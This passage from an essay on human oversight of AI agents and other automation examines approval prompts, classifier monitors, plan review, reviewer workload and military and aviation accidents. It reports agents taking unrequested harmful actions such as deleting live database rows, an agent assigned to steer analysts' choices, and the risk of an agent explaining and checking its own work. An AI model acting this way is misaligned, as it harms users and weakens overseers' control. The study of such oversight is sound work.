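| Delete old project files | High | Only if a copy exists | Digest, after a rule holds them for 30 days |
| Pay a new supplier, or one with new bank details | High | Rarely | Live decision |
| Answer a journalist | High | No | Live decision |
| Send an unpublished manuscript outside the group | High | No | Rule: forbid |

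Only two of the ten need her at the time, and both are rare. Deleting files would have been a third, but a rule moves them to an archive for 30 days, so the action is reversible and a digest is enough. Making an action reversible often takes less effort than finding someone to approve it.

Stakes and reversibility alone don't determine the right level of control for every row of the table. By those criteria, a rule would handle a single refusal to a student, but she needs the digest to see the pattern across refusals. Sending a manuscript is serious and irreversible, which would normally call for a live decision, but she never wants the agent to do it. Asking her each time would only give the agent a chance to talk her into it.

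Live decisions generally carry that risk. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The leader would do better to read the journalist's question and decide what she wants to say before she sees the agent's draft.

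The software should build the digest from the record of what the agent sent and paid, rather than let the agent write it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the system that acted may also be the one that explains and checks its own work.

The allocation should then change over time. After a few hundred clean invoices, she could check a sample instead of every one. If refusals to students pass a set share, the agent should send her each new one to decide before it acts, until she has worked out why. A new model or a new connection to the outside world should bring back the stricter settings for the actions it affects. Settings should tighten automatically but loosen only when she decides, because a mistaken tightening wastes an hour of her time, while a mistaken loosening could lose the group's money.

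### Handovers can cause mistakes of their own

People can also lose track of what is happening when they move between levels. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily lower the operator's performance. Johnson adds that when a system changes unexpectedly, the operator may fail to take over, believing that the automation will cope. In the steering experiment, performance also fell as the number of switches rose. On this evidence, a system that keeps adjusting the person's role could be worse than one with a fixed, mediocre division of work.

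But handovers do not always seem to do damage. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, 24 people worked by hand for ten minutes, with one task automated for ten, and by hand again for ten. They did no worse after taking the task back, and on average slightly better. The number of switches and the warning before each one seem to matter more than the handover itself. Johnson advises showing people which mode the system is in and why it changed, and letting them override the change quickly.

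Unlike an aircraft in flight, an office agent can pause while a person works out what is happening. An unsent email, for example, can wait until the research leader has read the thread. The designer should therefore make the agent stop in a safe state before it hands anything over. The objection still mostly holds where the process cannot stop, as when an agent is defending a network against an attack in progress. In those cases, people should change roles rarely and only after practice.

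### Who was in charge when it went wrong

A moving boundary can also leave it unclear who answers for a mistake. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice soon after the leader relaxed her checks, she can say the agent had earned her trust, the provider can say she chose the setting, and her deputy may have thought she was still reading every payment. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) raises a related worry that turning an active controller into a passive monitor is a problem when society still holds that person responsible for the result. Someone who moves between the two roles could be blamed for mistakes made in either.

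Defenders can reply that a written allocation of decisions makes responsibility clearer than a vague promise of human oversight. The table above lists who decides on each kind of action, and a dated record of every change to it would show who had that authority when an action was taken. Where several agents pass work to one another, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for keeping oversight coherent.

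Current practice falls far short of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents for clear descriptions of safeguards. Of these, 37 described records that let someone monitor the agent's actions, but only 6 described where checkpoints were placed, 2 described ways to recover from a mistake, and 1 described a way for affected people to challenge an action. The researchers chose the documents for their detail, and companies may have safeguards they do not publish. But with a full log and no checkpoint, the leader learns who paid the invoice only after the money has gone, and without a way to challenge the agent's actions, a student it has turned away all term may have nobody to complain to.

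## Do people catch the machine's errors?

Approving or vetoing an action, reading a weekly digest and reviewing a plan all depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. If people miss most errors at one of these points, putting someone there gives little protection, however much authority that person has.

### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

The classic experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), used the same kind of flight simulation as the engine-fault experiments. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

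After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people using the one whose reliability changed. Researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people check a machine less when it is usually right. People seem to settle on how much checking a machine needs when its reliability is constant, and changing reliability seems to prevent this.

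When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability was constant. They could see the faults, and missed them only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

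Rare failures make this worse. Suppose one in a thousand of the correspondence agent's drafts is harmful. At 36 drafts an hour, the research leader will meet a harmful one about once every 28 hours. Whenever she skips a check, she saves time for her own research and almost always nothing goes wrong, so she learns to skip more. When she does look, an odd sentence is much more likely to have an innocent explanation than to be a serious mistake, so she is inclined to let it pass. This need not be laziness, since a busy person has good reason to give little attention to something that rarely needs it. But one missed error can do more harm than all the time she saved was worth.

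Mitchell and colleagues add an explanation from psychology. Routine decisions encourage fast, habitual thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking mid-task. Someone who has responded the same way to forty similar prompts will probably respond that way to the next one.

The kind of work the machine does also matters. Across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, people generally performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. The trade-off was much sharper in experiments that compared a machine that only gathers and analyses information with one that also helps to choose the action. There the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90,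 though at most six experiments contributed to them. The trade-off is probably sharper there because people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation.

This is a problem for permission prompts, because by the time one appears, the agent has already chosen the command and the person can only accept or refuse it. Someone who approves every action is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, but no longer does the choosing, which seems to be the part of the work that keeps people alert.

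Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these 18 experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by observing complex systems. Their doubt is reasonable, since most participants were students doing simulated control tasks. Taking over after a complete breakdown is also a different job from spotting one bad action among many good ones. But the three experiments with experts did not show a clearly different pattern.

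### Doctors and pathologists with wrong advice

People who look at the machine's output can still make mistakes through automation bias, which means following the machine's advice instead of examining the evidence themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. People may miss the signs of an error, or see them and assume that the machine is right.

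*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

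Three doctors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases came with a flawed recommendation, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice the drop in these averages.

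The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice, because a physician who recognised and ignored a wrong suggestion would still have had to work out the diagnosis alone, while one in the other group had the right answer on the screen. But it is fairly clear that a recent 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice.

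In a follow-up published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether a better interface helps. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

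This result is moderately encouraging. The coloured ratings showed physicians where to look, which is what someone reviewing hundreds of outputs most needs to know. However, the researchers produced the ratings by averaging scores from three other AI models. Physicians caught more errors because those models had already flagged the suspicious cases, so the result supports combining human and machine checks more than it supports human checking alone.

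Experts may be harder to mislead if they commit to a view before seeing the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25% to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all the assessments, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

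The 7% figure understates the danger because the 560 assessments include cases where the expert and the AI were both right. An expert can abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one only when the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The advice also led experts to abandon correct judgments more often than it led them to correct mistakes. Still, most experts usually kept their first view, which supports the earlier suggestion that the research leader should decide what to tell a journalist before she reads the agent's draft.

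### One dangerous command among the permission prompts

In both trials with physicians, half of the recommendations shown to at least one group were wrong. Errors that frequent give people a reason to stay suspicious, whereas the user of an AI agent may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

Anthropic tested that situation before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

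The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that judges commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same ones, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
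|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which is the most important result for deciding where to put a person. A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

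The testers also stopped a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (5.2%) than of those it blocked (14.6%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, so a second check adds less than its own success rate would suggest.

These rates change the earlier calculation of when it is worth stopping to ask. In that example, one action in a thousand would do $100,000 of damage, and a $2 check was worth $50 because the approver caught half of the harmful actions. If the approver catches only 13.6%, the check is worth $13.60, which is still more than it costs when nothing else protects the user. But if a classifier is already in place and the person catches only 6 in 1,053 that it misses, each check is worth about 57 cents. On these assumptions,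 adding a human check to the classifier would be worth the interruption only if the possible damage exceeded about $350,000.

That figure holds only if people behave the same way when a classifier also checks the commands, which Anthropic did not test. People might examine commands much more carefully if they saw only a few unusual ones a day, or they might barely look at a command if they knew a classifier had already passed it.

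Detection also got worse as sessions went on. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the older findings on complacency, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Tiredness and habit cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter shifts and more breaks would not solve most of the problem.

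### How much the trial can support

The trial has serious limits. The testers were paid to finish a session and were not working on their own code or real projects, so they had much less reason to read a command than someone whose own files could disappear. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It says that, among companies that adopted Claude Code, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The choice of dangerous commands could have favoured the classifier, for example if they resembled the kinds of action it was built to block. An independent group should repeat the trial with its own commands.

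The reported results also don't include how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished them from dangerous ones. A tester who refused 5% of all prompts at random would also stop 5% of the dangerous commands. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, the 17% of dangerous commands they stopped early in a session shows some ability to recognise danger, but the 5% they stopped late in a session is hardly better than chance.

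However, only a very large bias could explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Even if real stakes tripled the human rate, it would still be only about 41%. The trial is therefore good evidence that ordinary approval of every command is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence about a careful expert who reviews one important decision. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

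The same account contains some evidence that people catch errors in real work. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach. Anthropic had collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so employees stopped at least some of them, possibly including some of the roughly nine the classifier missed. The collection can't show how often employees catch overreach, because it excludes any action that nobody noticed.

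### How users behave when the work is their own

Outside the trial, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported a few months earlier. People can approve this many prompts and still be reading them. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages to run, which in practice permits almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had also switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again"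 for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

These users moved from deciding individual actions to setting limits, but most did so to get rid of interruptions, and their limits were too broad to restrict much. Someone who allows every Python program to run has made one decision that covers thousands of later actions, probably with no more thought than they gave to a single prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules for this reason. People can therefore fail to check the limits they set as well as the actions they approve, and a poor decision about limits is in some ways worse, because nobody gets another chance to notice it at the next prompt.

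Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

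This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. At the time, they had to opt in to auto mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to live systems. If so, manual approval would have had more serious accidents even if both methods worked equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either method fails in general. They are consistent with the trial's result but add little to it.

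### Do people review plans more carefully?

Users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People at the policy level seem to be doing more than clicking through. This makes sense because a plan arrives less often than a prompt, usually before the work starts, and describes the job in terms the user cares about.

But users can reject a plan without having found a danger in it. They may prefer a different programming library, remember a requirement they forgot to mention, or want a simpler solution. Nobody planted errors in these plans, so the 39% doesn't measure whether users notice harmful flaws. Reading a plan can also create false confidence. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

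In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran an experiment that included flawed plans. They asked 248 people to use an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group of participants could edit the plan before work began, a second could approve, correct or replace each step as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

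Three of the original plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers scored each plan out of 5, before and after participants had the chance to edit it:

| Task | Original plan | Average with editing | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | Better |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | No clear change |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | Worse |
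| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | Worse |
| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | Worse |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | Worse |

People's edits improved one flawed plan but worsened another, along with all three good ones. The good plans got worse partly because they already had full marks and could not score any higher. Still, the results show that people changed plans without being able to tell which ones needed it. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan, but 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

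In the currency task, participants had trouble spotting a flaw that made the original plan fail every time. The customer wanted two exchanges, but the agent had put both into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so one exchange never happened. Although the instructions had explained that each step produced only one action, the success rate among people who could split the step in two rose only to between 10% and 13%.

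The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among people who saw the flawed plans as the agent wrote them, an average of only about 13% distrusted them, with a range of 3% to 21% depending on the task and the group. Letting people edit the plans did not make them better at trusting good plans and distrusting bad ones. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look reliable. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

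That average is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The two numbers measure different things, so the match is a coincidence, but neither is evidence that people are much better at finding flaws in plans than in single actions. Distrust was not always the right response, however. When the agent worked alone, the flawed plan for the credit card debt still led to the correct result 78% of the time, so participants who trusted it were usually right about the outcome.

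Involvement in the individual steps helped more consistently. In the task of planning a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, even though its plan was correct. When people could intervene during the work, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 23%, so most people still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, the group that could be involved in both the planning and the individual steps had the best success rate, 56%, against 54% for full automation, a difference too small to be reliable. Involvement also made the tasks more demanding and left people less confident.

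These results suggest that it isn't enough for a person to review a plan and then leave. Of 717 attempts with a plan that had full marks, 235 (about a third) still ended in the wrong result. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current agents carry out simple plans far more reliably. Their mistakes will be rarer and may look more plausible, and both changes would make them harder for a reviewer to catch.

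The experiment is also a poor test of the strongest case for the policy level, in which a person chooses a goal that only they can choose. He and colleagues wrote the tasks, so participants had no priorities of their own to defend. They proofread somebody else's plan for an errand, and the fatal flaw in the currency task was a formatting error. The research leader would probably notice quickly that a plan for her correspondence ignored her students, because she knows what she wants, but she might still miss a technical mistake in the same plan.

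### Planting errors at all three levels

None of these studies compares the three levels directly. Anthropic planted errors only in single actions, the physicians reviewed advice, and He and colleagues used small errands that participants did not care about. Researchers would have to plant comparable errors at all three levels in people's real work to settle where people catch the most.

A company could test this with volunteers who already use an AI agent for their jobs. At the action level, the software would occasionally show a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's trial. At the constraint level, it would show users a summary of their limits with one mistranslated. For example, a ban on sending unpublished work might cover only files labelled "confidential". At the policy level, it would present a plan that misreads the goal. The software would block anything a user wrongly approved, to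 prevent real damage.

The planted errors would have to be rare. If people met one every day, they would stay suspicious, and the researchers would overestimate how well people check in ordinary conditions. With one planted error per person, the study would need only about 130 people at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 14% and 28%.

Catch rates alone would not be enough to compare the levels, because one bad plan can do more damage than one bad command, and a plan takes longer to read. The researchers should estimate how much harm people prevent per hour of attention. They should also count the good commands, limits and plans that people reject or spoil. Anthropic did not report these mistakes, and they worsened results in the plan-editing experiment. Running each condition with and without an automatic checker would show what the person adds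 to the checker.

Another group would be worth including: people whose only job during the session is to review. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but almost everyone who approves an AI agent's actions today is also trying to finish their own work.

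## Is there time for a person to decide?

The share of a reviewer's time that AI agents take up is the number of agents, times the requests each makes per hour, times the seconds each review takes, divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. If the result is above 1, the reviewer can't review every request, even with no other work.

### How many agents one person can review

| Arrangement | Agents | Requests per agent per hour | Seconds per review | Load |
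|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action quickly | 10 | 30 | 20 | 1.67 |
| The same with half the agents | 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Escalate one request in thirty and review it carefully | 10 | 1 | 120 | 0.33 |

In the first arrangement, ten agents create 100 minutes of reviewing every hour. The reviewer can let the agents wait, and the backlog will grow by 40 minutes of work an hour, or spend 12 seconds on each request instead of 20. Escalating only one request in 30 cuts the work to 20 minutes an hour and gives the reviewer two minutes for each, but this works only if the other 29 are safe to let through.

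A load just below 1 still causes long delays, because requests arrive in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is the review time multiplied by *load* / (1 − *load*). The five agents in the second arrangement would wait an average of 100 seconds for each 20-second review. At a load of 0.95, the average wait would be more than six minutes. People also perform worse before they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), the performance of people redirecting simulated missiles in flight fell once they were busy more than about 70% of the time.

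Robotics researchers have a related measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed it from two quantities: neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long each spell of attention lasts. Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. An agent that needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes has a neglect time of 100 seconds, so its fan-out is 6. An agent that needs two minutes every hour has a fan-out of 30. In each case, the review load reaches exactly 1 at that number of agents.

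The number of drones an operator can handle in practice is lower than the fan-out. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also counts the time drones spend waiting while the operator deals with another drone, works out what is going on, or fails to notice that one needs help. Including this time cut the estimates of capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even under management by exception, where the drones rarely had to queue, the estimate fell by 36%. If office agents were similar, a person with a fan-out of 6 could handle between two and four agents.

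All of this assumes that a request can wait until a person gets to it, but a decision about an incoming missile can't wait. Air defence and aviation have decades of experience with decisions that have to be made in a minute or less.

### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. In automatic mode, it fires on a target that meets its criteria unless the crew intervenes within seconds, an arrangement called management by exception. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

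The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot battery's crew believed they were under attack. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of an equipment fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

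According to the inquiry, the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. If they had held fire a little longer, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. A person had also set the criteria for an anti-radiation missile too loosely, long before the war and with plenty of time to think. The criteria covered weapons from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have had.

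On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference between radars. A commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without an order to fire.

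The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false.

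To correct for that, a crew needs information from somewhere other than the same screen, and a minute is enough only if that information is already at hand. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. It also warned that Patriot's automatic operation had been designed for heavy missile attacks, in which people would have little time to take part.

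### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled part of his collision warning system and the main telephone lines, and a delayed flight into another airport took up much of his attention.

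Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, in an emergency, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing that TCAS had contradicted it. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

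Either safeguard would probably have worked alone. The aircraft would have missed each other if the Tupolev had descended while the Boeing stayed level, or if both crews had followed TCAS. The German investigators' 2004 report blamed the late warning from air traffic control and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. It also found that the international rules and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory on which order took priority. The problem was already known because two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after a similar conflict in January 2001.

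In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

The rule gives priority to the machine because it coordinates both aircraft and has more recent information than the controller. But a person still flies the manoeuvre and can refuse a dangerous one. Regulators decided in advance whom to trust, a difficult choice that they could take months over.

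The accident also shows a risk of adding human approval on top of an automatic safeguard. Two checks are safer than one only if everyone knows beforehand which prevails when they disagree, because 36 seconds is not enough time to work that out.

### A fighter aircraft that takes over from its pilot

The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s in 2014. It reverses the usual arrangement because the pilot decides the individual actions and the machine enforces the limit that the aircraft must not hit the ground.

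The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Older systems only warned the pilot, which is little help to someone who is disoriented or has fainted in a tight turn. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft up before the student could. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

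The system's engineers ranked three aims in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting their low flying. It therefore waits until after a competent pilot would normally have acted, and the pilot can still cancel the recovery.

Few limits are as easy to enforce as this one. The ground doesn't move, pilots almost never have a good reason to hit it, a computer can calculate the danger, and an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of flying. The Patriot crews faced a much harder choice because a wrong launch and a missed missile could both kill people. Automatic action at high speed is easiest to justify when one of the two possible errors is nearly harmless, as it is with trading limits.

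### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raises the question of time on a much larger scale. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That is an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

The Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them, and choose a unit and a weapon for each. After a strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said such tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can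 react".

If one person needed an hour to check each target, checking 340 targets a day would take 43 people working eight-hour shifts. Bloomberg reported in September that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. This source is a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than Bloomberg's findings. At the same rate, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 125 people.

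Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had recently shrunk from ten people to one. One person working eight hours on 1,000 targets would have 29 seconds for each, while ten people sharing the work would have just under five minutes. These figures leave out the lawyers and intelligence analysts who also review targets, but they show how much the cut reduced the time this team could give each one.

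The pace could rise much further. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If each target took an hour to check, 1,000 reviewers would have to be working at all times. They also cite reports that about 5,000 targets were struck in the first 96 hours, which is hard to reconcile with Central Command's count of 5,500 by 11 March, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

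However, an average rate is weak evidence of how long anyone had to consider a particular target. A military may know about a building for years before striking it, and can check it at any time during those years.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

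The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show a single site in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one updated the database.

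All the main accounts agree that the target data were out of date and that people, not software, authorised strikes. They disagree about why nobody caught the mistake and how much AI contributed to it.

The earliest detailed account, Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor in March, largely cleared AI of blame. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said analysts had missed both changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. The military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list built over decades. People would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the record.

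In July, CNN's sources described a more culpable failure. The Pentagon's target-development software had displayed warnings that the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. Senior commanders, rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had still not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. One US official said a separate independent investigation was meant to replace it.

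Bloomberg's September account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), gave AI a larger part. Based on people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, it reported that Maven used the outdated record and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, a form of automation bias. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site before the strike. According to Erfan, some staff had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

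| Account | What went wrong | Level that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed the change, and reviewers relied on an old record | Action level, because the people who approved the target lacked the facts |
| Cohen and CNN's earlier report, July | Commanders bypassed warnings to check the data again | Constraint level, because a person could set aside the condition for stopping |
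| Bloomberg in September, as summarised by EconoTimes | Staff had minutes, overtrusted Maven and had no civilian-harm review | Action and constraint levels, under a pace and staffing chosen at the policy level |

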